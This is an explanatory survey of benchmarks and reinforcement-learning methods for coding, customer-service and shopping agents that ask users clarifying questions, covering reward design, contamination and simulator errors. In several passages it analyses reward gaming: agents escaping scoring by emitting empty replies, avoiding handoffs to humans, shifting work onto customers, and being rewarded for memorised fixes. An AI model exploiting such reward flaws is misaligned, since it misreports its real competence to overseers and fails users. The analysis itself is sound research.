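When an agent repairs existing code, the code limits how much the user can leave unsaid. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers new software, where the client may be the only source of many requirements. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from conversations between clients and freelancers, and two human reviewers checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

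The agent begins with an incomplete request and a folder of starter files. It questions a simulated client for as long as it likes and then writes the software without further help. Another language model, the *supervisor*, reviews each of the client's replies before the agent sees it and sends back any that are wrong, incomplete or broader than the question. The *implementation score* is the share of tasks in which the finished software passes every test. The *clarification score* is the average mark of a separate copy of the agent, which starts from the same conversation and answers 512 questions about the requirements across the 100 tasks. Using a separate copy prevents these questions from revealing requirements to the copy that writes the code.

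| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, each implementation score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the leading models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra came first, but it also helped write the tasks and tests, which may have given it an advantage.

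The value of asking is much clearer. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without a client, 49% when it could ask questions, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores for Luna and 52% for Flash.

The gap remained partly because the agents stopped asking too soon. Questions were unlimited and carried no penalty, yet the models ended their conversations with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed, on average. They also misunderstood some answers, later misdescribing 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In other cases, the agent understood the requirement but didn't carry it out. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, but its program converted the data into a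 valid empty list instead.

The agents did worse when they could switch between asking and coding throughout the task. Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements. The agents may also have asked less at the start because they could ask later, which would fit their lower clarification scores in this version. The result doesn't show that early questions are better in general, since an agent that repairs existing code may have to investigate before asking.

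### Conditions for a valid test

A test of whether an agent asks is valid only if the missing fact affects the result. Another Astropy report concerns `InheritDocstrings`, code that copies documentation from one class to another but skips properties. The summary still names the code and explains that it relies on a check for functions, which misses properties. A capable agent could probably fix the bug from this alone, but it would fail the detection test for not asking. In training, such tasks give the agent no more reason to ask than complete instructions do. Pu and colleagues run trials that can identify these cases as benign. *Asking What Matters* (2026) estimates which kinds of missing information affect success most.

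The missing fact must also be absent from the repository. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where `InheritDocstrings` was and received the path `astropy/utils/misc.py`, which a text search for the name would have found. Vijayvargiya and colleagues deliberately gave the simulated author such paths to see which models would ask for them. Deepseek-v2 obtained paths for 31% of the issues and solved 13% of those, compared with 5% of the rest. Sonnet 4 obtained them for 12% and solved 67% of those, compared with 61% of the rest. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty. Still, some of the measured benefit of asking probably comes from the simulated user supplying facts the agent could have found by searching. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to interrupt people for facts it could look up, unless the reward penalizes interruptions enough.

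The simulated author must also answer only what the agent asked. If it replies to "Can you tell me more?" with the entire report, a vague question gets as much information as a precise one, and the test overstates what asking would achieve with a real person. An author that reveals too much may even give away the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 32.67% of successful patches on SWE-bench involved solutions already present in the issue text or comments, and the simulated author in *Ambig-SWE* has both the text and the discussion. The standard prompt for LHAW's simulator tells it to answer just the question, but also to find what is missing and supply the exact values, so an agent that simply asks what the user left out could well receive every removed detail.

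The opposite error, a false or incomplete answer, makes asking look less useful than it is. The supervisor's corrections in *SWE-Clar* give a rough idea of how often this happens. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and in 46% of those cases a wrong draft became a correct reply, so without the review about 6% of all replies would have misled the agent. In another 3% of the 561, a correct draft became a wrong reply. The simulators in the other two benchmarks have no such reviewer.

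Finally, the tests have to accept any correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions, and OpenAI recommends moving to another benchmark. If a test requires a detail that even the complete report lacks, the simulated author can't supply it, and the agent isn't rewarded for asking a sensible question.

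### Issues the model has already seen

SWE-bench issues and their repairs have been public for years, so a model may have read both during its original training. It can then fill a gap in the instructions from memory, which looks like skilful guessing. One issue in *Ambig-SWE* concerned two-digit years in web dates. Working from the summary with no user to ask, Qwen 3 Coder recited internet standards, decided that the code's cutoff year of 70 was wrong, and wrote a correct fix without much exploration. One can't tell from the log of the run whether the model relied on general knowledge of those standards, which would also help in other projects, or on memory of this particular repair, which wouldn't.

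Asking looks less valuable when the agent already remembers some of the repairs. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 issues when it can ask and would solve 30 from the summaries by reasoning alone. If it remembers the repairs for 15 of the 30 issues it would otherwise need to ask about, it solves 45 without a user, and the apparent gain from asking falls from 30 issues to 15. Memory also harms training, because rollouts that rely on it succeed while avoiding any penalty for asking. The update therefore favours guessing, and the agent may carry that habit over to private code it has never seen.

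Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models remember, using a method that resembles a test with missing details. They showed each model an issue's identification number and a few fragments of its description, but no code, and gradually revealed more. Human experts checked whether the model produced specifics it hadn't yet been shown. Each model did so for more than 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%. The identification number may have helped, since it identifies a single issue.

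Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, rearranging the code, and rewording the issues. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The disguise caused no such drop on issues newer than the models, so it probably removed familiar cues without making the tasks inherently harder. *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded the issues it identified as contaminated, which lowered the success rates of ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%. Both results come from complete issue descriptions. The effect could be larger when details are missing, because models can then use memory to fill in missing instructions as well as to replace some of the reasoning.

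Some developers now screen for memorization. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of it from the main scores it reported for Claude Opus 4.7. The trials in LHAW also provide some protection, because a task that the tested model can solve from memory will not count as critical. But another model may have memorized that task, which may be one reason Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the critical coding tasks without asking. Moving to newer public benchmarks helps only for a time. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reports that the leading models' success rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and exposure to the problems could account for some of that increase.

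Researchers could also use the procedure from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* as a filter, by giving the model the shortened issue without the code and dropping the task if the model can supply the missing detail. The *SWE-Clar* tasks have less of this problem for now because they come from private conversations. But Li and colleagues have published the tasks and their reference solutions, so future models may train on them.

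## Customer-service and web tasks that depend on the user

Unlike a coding agent, which can often fix a bug without asking anyone, a customer-service agent can rarely finish a request without asking the customer questions. The customer knows things that no tool can look up, such as who is writing, which items they want to change, and what they would accept if their first choice is out of stock. The agent needs to ask for the right information before changing a record, because a mistake may be harder to undo than a bad patch, which a programmer can usually reverse. For example, a shop may allow only one exchange per order.

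### A policy, a database and a customer

Yao, Shinn and colleagues built τ-bench around two invented businesses. The retail business has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. In each task, the agent starts with a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records.

Under the retail policy, the agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a customer ID. The agent must also describe any change and get the customer's consent before making it. The tools enforce some rules. For example, they return an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the written policy. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on cabin and membership level, but the booking tool accepts any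 number of paid bags the agent enters.

A language model plays the customer, following a short instruction that the agent never sees. The simulated customer reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Yao, Shinn and their co-authors worded each instruction so that only one final database state would be correct, and ran every retail task at least 40 times to catch ambiguities.

The reward depends on both the final database and what the agent tells the customer. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the rules allow only the return or the exchange, not both. She prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

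In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. A shop couldn't rely on such an agent, but the inconsistency is useful for GRPO because it produces groups of attempts with both successes and failures.

### One exchange, step by step

In another retail task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He wants a keyboard like the one he has but with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard has a coloured backlight, he will accept one without a backlight. His first message gives the order number and mentions a couple of exchanges, but gives no details about them.

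| What the agent needs | Where it can find it |
|---|---|
| The customer's identity | The customer |
| What the order contains and whether it has arrived | The order record |
| Which items to exchange, and for what | The customer |
| Which keyboards and thermostats are in stock | The product records |
| What to give up if no keyboard has every feature | The customer |
| Whether to exchange anything else | The customer |

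In the published conversation, the agent first asked for an email address, which the customer, Rossi, was not comfortable giving. The policy also accepts a name and postcode, so the agent can ask for those instead. It can then open the order, ask what he wants in place of the keyboard and the thermostat, and search the stock. Once he has agreed to both exchanges, it makes them in a single call.

The GPT-4o agent exchanged one item before dealing with the other. That call changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", which made the second exchange impossible because the exchange tool only accepts orders marked as delivered. The customer had approved the first exchange without knowing about this rule. Asking about the other item would have taken one more turn, but the agent had to do it before the call because asking afterwards couldn't reverse the status change.

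Yao, Shinn and their co-authors examined 36 failures by this agent. A quarter were wrong decisions like this one, and about a fifth left part of the customer's request undone. The remaining 55% involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. Better questions would prevent only some of these. For example, one agent knew what kind of lamp the customer wanted but picked the wrong one from the stock list.

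### When the customer has tools too

In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the agent can see the customer's account but not their phone. The simulated customer has 30 tools for the phone, half for checking its state and half for changing it, and uses one only when the agent asks. The agent learns the result only from what the customer reports.

Barres and colleagues generate these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more tool calls that repair it, and a test of the final state. In one task, the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is dislodged. The customer reports no service, and the agent asks them to check the phone. They find airplane mode on and switch it off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognize it, and has the customer reinsert it. The task counts as solved if the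 phone is connected at the end.

Combining such faults yields 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. A program confirms that each task remains unsolved until every repair is complete. The telecom score depends only on these tests of the final state. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that a pass in retail or airline requires both a correct database and the necessary information in the agent's messages.

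A good question in the telecom tasks must be one the customer can act on. As mentioned earlier, working through the customer lowered performance by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Agents also tended to do better with a customer described as comfortable with phones than with one described as a nervous retired librarian. The simulated customer performs one action at a time and asks the agent to split up any longer list, so some turns are unavoidable.

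### Training with a customer in every rollout

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on τ-bench conversations with a simulated customer. The agents were Qwen3 models, which are open-weight models from Alibaba, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They ran without the long reasoning that Qwen3 can write before it answers.

Training had two stages. The first, the *cold start*, was meant to give the models enough basic competence to succeed sometimes. The models learned to imitate about 2,000 example conversations from nine scenarios. In five of the scenarios, language models played the agent, the customer and the tools, while in the other four, real tool servers executed the calls. Human annotators and another language model removed faulty examples.

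The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each task, the model produced eight rollouts of up to 30 turns, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The update excluded the customer's messages and the tool results, as in Sun and colleagues' version. A rollout received a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent mention certain facts because they found that it made it harder for the model to learn to use the tools correctly. In the water-bottle task, an agent could now earn full reward by returning the bottle without telling the customer either amount. The simpler reward therefore gives the agent one less reason to communicate well.

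The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four runs with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| Model | Stage | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Original | 40.0 | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B | After cold start | 36.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 8B | After reinforcement learning | 56.5 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| 14B | Original | 46.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 |
| 14B | After cold start | 50.8 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
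| 14B | After reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| 32B | Original | 47.6 | 18.5 | 24.8 |
| 32B | After cold start | 58.9 | 36.0 | 19.3 |
| 32B | After reinforcement learning | 72.6 | 46.5 | 28.3 |

The retail and airline gains are large, but they probably overstate what the models learned. Zhao and colleagues trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, exactly the numbers in its test sets, so the models had probably practised on the tasks later used to test them. Telecom is a cleaner test because it was not used in the reinforcement learning. On telecom, all three models ended only about 3 points above where they started. The cold start had lowered their telecom scores, and most of the rise during reinforcement learning recovered that loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to habits that suited the example conversations but not telecom.

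They also trained the 32B model with each stage alone. The last column of the next table comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and covers requests that leave out a detail the agent needs for a tool call.

| Training of the 32B model | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | Missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
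| Cold start only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 28.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 20.0 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 30.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone improved results in all three customer-service domains but did not change the score for missing details. Nearly all of the improvement in that score came from imitating examples. Reinforcement learning may not have raised it because a τ-bench agent always has to question the customer, so it gets little practice at deciding whether a request is complete. However, these results come from a single training run, and the leaderboard's tasks also differ from τ-bench in other ways.

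### What the final result teaches by itself

An outcome reward can teach an agent to ask for the right details before it acts. Suppose that in four of eight rollouts of Rossi's task, the agent settles both items before calling the exchange tool, and in the other four it exchanges the keyboard first. The first four earn 1 and the others earn 0. The update then favours collecting all the details before the call, even though the reward has no term for asking questions.

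The same reward does not penalize extra turns. If one successful agent asks four questions and another asks twelve, both earn 1 and receive the same advantage. This sets the interruption penalty $c$ to zero in the rule for when a question is worth asking, so the agent should ask any question that raises the chance of success, even slightly. An agent that could look up an order number may also learn to ask the customer to repeat it, in case the first message contained a typo.

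A rollout fails if it reaches the 30-turn cap before the agent has finished, and every extra exchange gives the simulated customer another chance to make a mistake. Both limits are technical and don't reflect what a customer would tolerate. In τ²-bench, some customers are instructed to show mild frustration after a failed repair, but their frustration doesn't affect the score.

In MUA-RL, the number of turns per rollout rose early in training and then settled at about 21 to 23, while the length of the agent's responses hardly changed. Turns include both messages to the customer and database calls, so the turn count doesn't show how many questions the agent asked. The agents also became less likely to transfer the customer to a human. This makes sense for tasks where the correct outcome is a change to the database, because a transfer earns a reward of 0. In a real shop, it could lead an agent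 to keep working on a problem it should hand over.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, do charge for extra steps, but only for tool calls. If a task needs $n$ calls, the agent has a budget of $B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil$, and the penalty for making $m$ calls is

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, m - B)}{B}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. Training with this and several other reward terms raised the τ²-bench scores of four small models by 3.5 to 6.8 points. A charge on tool calls alone could have an unwanted effect in conversations with customers. If looking up an order has a price and asking about it doesn't, an agent near its budget has a reason to pass the work to the customer.

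### A separate model that asks after tool calls

Deng and colleagues added a questioning model, which they call a clarifier, to τ-bench. They trained the clarifier and left the agents it serves unchanged. In their main example, a tool returns an error because the agent's request lacks a detail, and the clarifier asks the customer for that detail before the agent tries again. The clarifier can also ask after a successful call.

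The simulated customer used in training was stricter than τ-bench's and revealed information only when asked a specific, relevant question. Deng and colleagues warn that if the customer shared information more freely, the clarifier could earn its reward by asking generic questions. They trained the clarifier on retail conversations and tested it on separate retail tasks and on airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Average success across five agents | Questions per task |
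|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained model helped agents more than a prompted model nearly five times its size did, and it asked fewer than half as many questions. The gain varied by agent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 improving from 33.3% to 39.7% but GLM-4-32B only from 15.0% to 16.5%. Even giving the weakest Qwen agent a full statement of the customer's wishes raised its success only from 15.4% to 18%, so missing information was not its main problem. These scores are far below those in MUA-RL, where the same 8B model solved 40% of the retail tasks without any training. The set-ups clearly differ, so scores can be compared only within each paper.

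Before making a call that changes records, an agent has to decide whether to ask the user. Waiting for the tool result works well when the result is an error, since a rejected call usually changes nothing, but the tool may accept a wrong change. In Rossi's case, the first exchange succeeded, so a clarifier that read the result would have asked about the thermostat too late, after the exchange had gone through.

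### A shopping agent that can ask

On shopping sites, the missing information is often a preference the user has not stated. In *Orion* (2026), Hu, Ge and colleagues trained an agent to search for products, recommend them and write reviews for a particular user. The agent can call the site's functions or choose a *disambiguation action*, which asks the user to clarify something vague. It also has a profile of the user's tastes based on past purchases and reviews, so it may be able to infer a preference without asking.

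The experiments used the histories of 1,000 real Amazon customers, but language models wrote the vague requests and played the users. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, first imitated 400 example conversations in which the simulated user knew the right answer and revealed details only when asked. Hu and colleagues then trained it with GRPO. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the user's goal. Added to this reward was a score between −1 and 1 for each step, given by another language model that judged how well the action matched the user's preferences.

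| Version | Result accuracy | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 44.3% | 3.83 |
| Imitation only | 34.7% | 4.4 |
| No disambiguation action | 32.1% | 6.4 |

These figures are averages over the three kinds of task. The steps include questions to the user, so asking shortened the work overall. Hu and colleagues observe that the agent wasted steps on trial and error when it couldn't ask. If they blocked questions only during testing, some of the loss may come from removing an action the agent had learned to rely on.

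Orion's reward doesn't isolate the value of asking either. The improvement from 34.7% to 44.3% reflects better use of the profile and the site's functions as well as any improvement in the agent's questions. The judge also scores every step, so a long series of actions that each score well could earn more than a quick success. This apparently didn't happen, since the agent took fewer steps after reinforcement learning.

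### Current scores and faults in the tests

Current models solve far more of the telecom tasks than earlier models did. In 2025, Barres and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, 2026) tested newer models on the English tasks while preparing a Japanese version. The table shows the percentage solved under their corrected scoring.

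| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.9 | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.9 | 28.7 | 52.0 |

The correction concerns empty replies and malformed tool calls. The original software treats these as technical faults, retries up to three times, and then excludes the run from the average. An agent that fails in these ways on hard tasks can therefore score as if it had never attempted them. The correction made little difference to the strongest models, but without it Qwen3.5-4B would have scored 93.3% on the airline tasks instead of 28.7%. The original rule would be harmful in training, because an agent could avoid a bad result by producing nothing.

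About 10% of the retail and airline tasks are also invalid, either because no agent can solve them or because they have no single correct answer. In some, the customer's instruction doesn't say which of several payment cards to use, although only one counts as correct. The agent may ask which card to use and still fail because the simulated customer picks one at random. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the valid airline tasks but only 27.8% of the six that Yano and colleagues later repaired. In training on such tasks, chance determines whether the agent is rewarded or penalized for asking the same question.

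The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The annotators found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, which give the customer a definite state to report. In the Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs, and a language model that reviewed the failures attributed 36 to the customer and 23 to the agent. Yano and colleagues suspect that the simulated customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

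GRPO also gets little training signal when scores are high. If a model solves 98.5% of the telecom tasks, at least 88% of its groups of eight rollouts will contain only successes, and those groups produce no update under a pass-or-fail reward.

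## Charging the agent for the user's effort

The pass-or-fail reward in MUA-RL doesn't penalize the agent for asking questions, so it ignores a trade-off that Yao and colleagues describe in their work on Behavioral Agentic Optimization. An agent has to ask enough to adapt to what the user wants, but too many questions leave the user less satisfied. The simplest remedy is a flat penalty for every question, though it has problems that the next section covers. Sun and colleagues instead make the penalty depend on how much effort each question requires from the user.

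PPP is a training method named after the three things it rewards. Productivity means success at the task, proactivity means asking questions that are easy to answer, and personalization means asking them in the way the user prefers. The agent trains in UserVille, an environment that turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations with simulated users.

### From precise prompts to vague ones

UserVille uses a language model to make complete prompts vague. The model keeps at most one key detail and removes or generalizes the rest. This shortens SWE-bench issues from an average of 194 words to 11, and questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, from an average of 97 to 18.

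One research question describes, with ages and dates, a child who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018, and asks what colour shirt police said the child was wearing in 2018. The vague version asks only what colour shirt "they" were last seen wearing when they went missing in 2018. An agent could search for a long time without identifying the child, but the simulated user can supply the missing facts.

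### Twenty kinds of user

Each simulated user has a setting that determines how the agent should ask questions. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 of these settings, which they call preferences, and used 12 for training. The table shows what the agent loses by ignoring each of the 12.

| Preference | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 1 if the agent asks at all |
| Ask only at the beginning | 1 if the agent asks later |
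| Ask everything in one turn | 1 if the agent asks in more than one turn |
| Ask in at least three turns | 1 for each turn short of three |
| Offer a choice of answers | 0.5 for each question that doesn't |
| Ask one question at a time | 0.5 for each violation |
| Ask briefly | 0.1 for each violation |
| Ask in detail | 0.1 for each violation |
| Ask an amateur only simple questions | 0.1 for each violation |
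| Try to solve the problem before asking | 0.1 for each violation |
| Professional user | None |
| No preference | None |

Simple rules check the top four preferences, and the language model that plays the user judges the other six that carry a penalty. Some preferences also affect how the simulated user answers. A user who prefers multiple-choice questions replies "I don't know" to any other kind, and the amateur does the same with technical questions.

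Sun and colleagues kept the remaining eight preferences for testing. Each preference requires questions in Italian, in at least five languages, in capital letters, without commas, in JSON format, with a joke, with at least three lines of quoted code or text, or in exactly three sentences.

### Grading a question by where its answer lies

The simulated user also grades the effort that each question demands.

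| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the original, precise prompt |
| Medium | The answer isn't there, and the user thinks about it but declines to answer |
| High | The answer isn't there, and the user has to do extra work to find it, such as reading code or documentation |

In the SWE-bench rollout mentioned earlier, removing a column from a time series produced a confusing error, and the agent asked which sequence of operations had caused it. The original report contained that sequence, so the question was low-effort. Asking which function checks the columns would have been high-effort, because the user would have had to inspect the code.

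These grades measure effort only roughly. A request to repeat everything in the bug report counts as low-effort because the simulator already has the text, but a real person might have to type it out. A question about the user's operating system counts as medium- or high-effort if the report doesn't mention it, although most people could answer at once. The difference between medium and high also depends partly on the user's willingness to help, since the same question brings a larger penalty if the user goes looking for the answer than if the user gives up.

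### Three rollouts and their rewards

The total reward for a rollout is

$$R = R_{\text{prod}} + R_{\text{proact}} + R_{\text{pers}}$$

$R_{\text{prod}}$ is the task score. The effort term is

$$R_{\text{proact}} = 0.05\,b - 0.1\,m - 0.5\,h$$

where $b$ is 1 if all the agent's questions were low-effort and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the number of medium-effort questions, and $h$ is the number of high-effort ones. $R_{\text{pers}}$ gives another 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts the penalties listed above if it doesn't.

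The next table leaves out the preference term and assumes that a rollout without questions earns no bonus. It shows two versions of the rollout with three poor questions because the result depends on how poor the questions are.

| What the agent did | Task score | Effort term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed wrongly without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asked one low-effort question, then succeeded | 1 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
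| Asked three medium-effort questions, then succeeded | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asked three high-effort questions, then succeeded | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

An agent that asks three medium-effort questions still earns a much higher reward than one that guesses wrongly, but an agent that asks three high-effort questions earns a lower one. In evaluation, Sun and colleagues also count a wrong answer to a vague prompt as high-effort if the agent didn't ask anything, because the user has to find and correct the mistake. If the training reward deducted 0.5 for this, the wrong answer would also earn −0.5.

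The preference term can cancel the reward for success. If the user wants no questions, an agent that asks one low-effort question and succeeds earns 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05. An agent that asks nothing and fails earns the same amount, from the 0.05 bonus for respecting the preference.

### How much a question has to help

Under the break-even rule, a question with a penalty of 0.1 has to raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, and one with a penalty of 0.5 by more than 50. If the agent has already asked a low-effort question, asking a higher-effort one also loses the bonus, which raises these thresholds to 15 and 55 points.

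The agent earns the bonus with its first low-effort question and isn't penalized for asking more, even if none of them help. The reward therefore discourages difficult questions but not frequent easy ones, except where a preference limits them.

The penalty for a medium-effort question works in a less obvious way. Since the user declines to answer, the question almost never helps, and an agent that knew the grade in advance wouldn't ask it. The penalty matters because the agent doesn't know. Let $r$ be the probability that the original prompt contains the answer, and let $g$ be the gain in the chance of success if it does. If the only other possibility is a refusal, asking is worthwhile when

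$$r\,(g + 0.05) - 0.1\,(1 - r) > 0$$

At $r = 0.5$, asking raises the agent's expected reward only if the answer adds more than 5 percentage points, and at $r = 0.2$ only if it adds more than 35. When $r$ is above two thirds, asking raises the expected reward even if the answer is useless, because the expected bonus is larger than the expected penalty.

### What clipping does to the penalties

These calculations use the reward before clipping. In the formula that Sun and colleagues print for the advantage, the limits of 0 and 1 apply only to the rollout's own reward:

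$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_i, 0, 1) - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The formula clips each reward but calculates the mean and standard deviation from the original rewards, which leads to strange results. For example, four failed rollouts in which the agent asked zero, one, one and two high-effort questions have rewards of 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, with a mean of −0.5. Clipping turns each reward into 0, which is 0.5 above the mean. All four rollouts then get an advantage of about +1.41, so the update reinforces both failure and poor questions. If every rollout earned 1.05 instead, clipping would lower each reward to 1, and the formula would divide −0.05 by zero.

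The training software therefore probably clips all the rewards before it computes the mean and standard deviation. That avoids both problems but still changes the incentives:

- A full success with a reward of 1.05 counts as 1, the same as a success without any bonus. The bonus has an effect only when the task score is below 1 or when it offsets a penalty.
- A failed rollout can't go below 0, so the agent pays nothing for bothering the user and then failing anyway.
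- Two high-effort questions reduce a success to 0, and a third makes no difference.

Clipping also reduces how much a question must improve the chance of success to be worth asking. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p_0$ if it guesses and $p_1$ if it asks. With a pass-or-fail task score, a high-effort question leaves an average reward of $0.5\,p_1$, because the penalty counts only when the agent succeeds. Asking is better when $0.5\,p_1$ exceeds $p_0$, which means the question must more than double the chance of success. On a hard task, a high-effort question that raises the chance from 10% to 30% would be worth asking, since 0.15 is more than 0.10. Without clipping, this 20-point gain would fall short of the required 50 points. Clipping therefore makes high-effort questions easiest to justify on tasks where the agent is likely to fail.

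### What the ability to ask adds

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, for 200 steps of GRPO with GPT-5-Nano simulating the user. Each training task appeared with a vague prompt for each of the 12 preferences and once with its precise prompt, so only one prompt in 13 was complete.

To save computing, the coding agent trained on *function localization*, in which it reads a project and lists the functions that need changing without editing them. Its score is F1, which combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that it lists. It was tested on 488 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The research agent trained on 450 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and was tested on another 100.

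The following localization scores come from *On the Quest of User-Effective AI Agents*, a talk by Zhou (2026), one of Sun's co-authors. The two agents without a user were trained on task success alone, and the agent with a user was trained on the full reward.

| Prompt | User available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | No | 58.5 | 64.2 |
| Vague | No | 36.5 | 44.0 |
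| Vague | Yes | 36.0 | 57.7 |

Before training, the model gained nothing from being able to ask. After training, the agent with a user scored 13.7 points higher than the agent without one, which closed about two thirds of the gap between vague and precise prompts. The introduction to Sun and colleagues' paper attributes a larger rise, from 44.11 to 64.50, to interaction. However, their results section gives these as the scores for vague and precise prompts, both without interaction, so the difference shows how much vague prompts lower the score.

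### Removing one part of the reward at a time

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the agent without the effort term, without the preference term, and with only the task score. The *proactivity score* is the percentage of sessions that stay low-effort throughout. The *personalization score* is the percentage of sessions that follow the user's preference, among those in which the agent asked something. All results are for vague prompts and are averaged over the 20 preferences.

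On function localization, the scores were:

| Model or reward | F1 | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Full reward | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| No effort term | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| No preference term | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Task score only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the task score is the percentage of correct answers, they were:

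| Model or reward | Correct | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.50 | 43.15 | 71.36 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Full reward | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |
| No effort term | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| No preference term | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| Task score only | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |

Training with the full reward raised the average of the six scores from 45.32 to 62.04. This gain of 16.7 points is over Sun and colleagues' own untrained model, though they present it as an improvement over strong baselines including GPT-5. GPT-5 averaged 40.40, which is 21.6 points below the trained model.

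On localization, an agent trained on the task score alone found the right functions about as well as one trained on the full reward (56.77 against 56.26). But with the task score alone, proactivity stayed close to its untrained level and personalization fell by more than 11 points. The extra reward terms therefore made the agent much more considerate of the user, by these measures, with almost no loss in task success.

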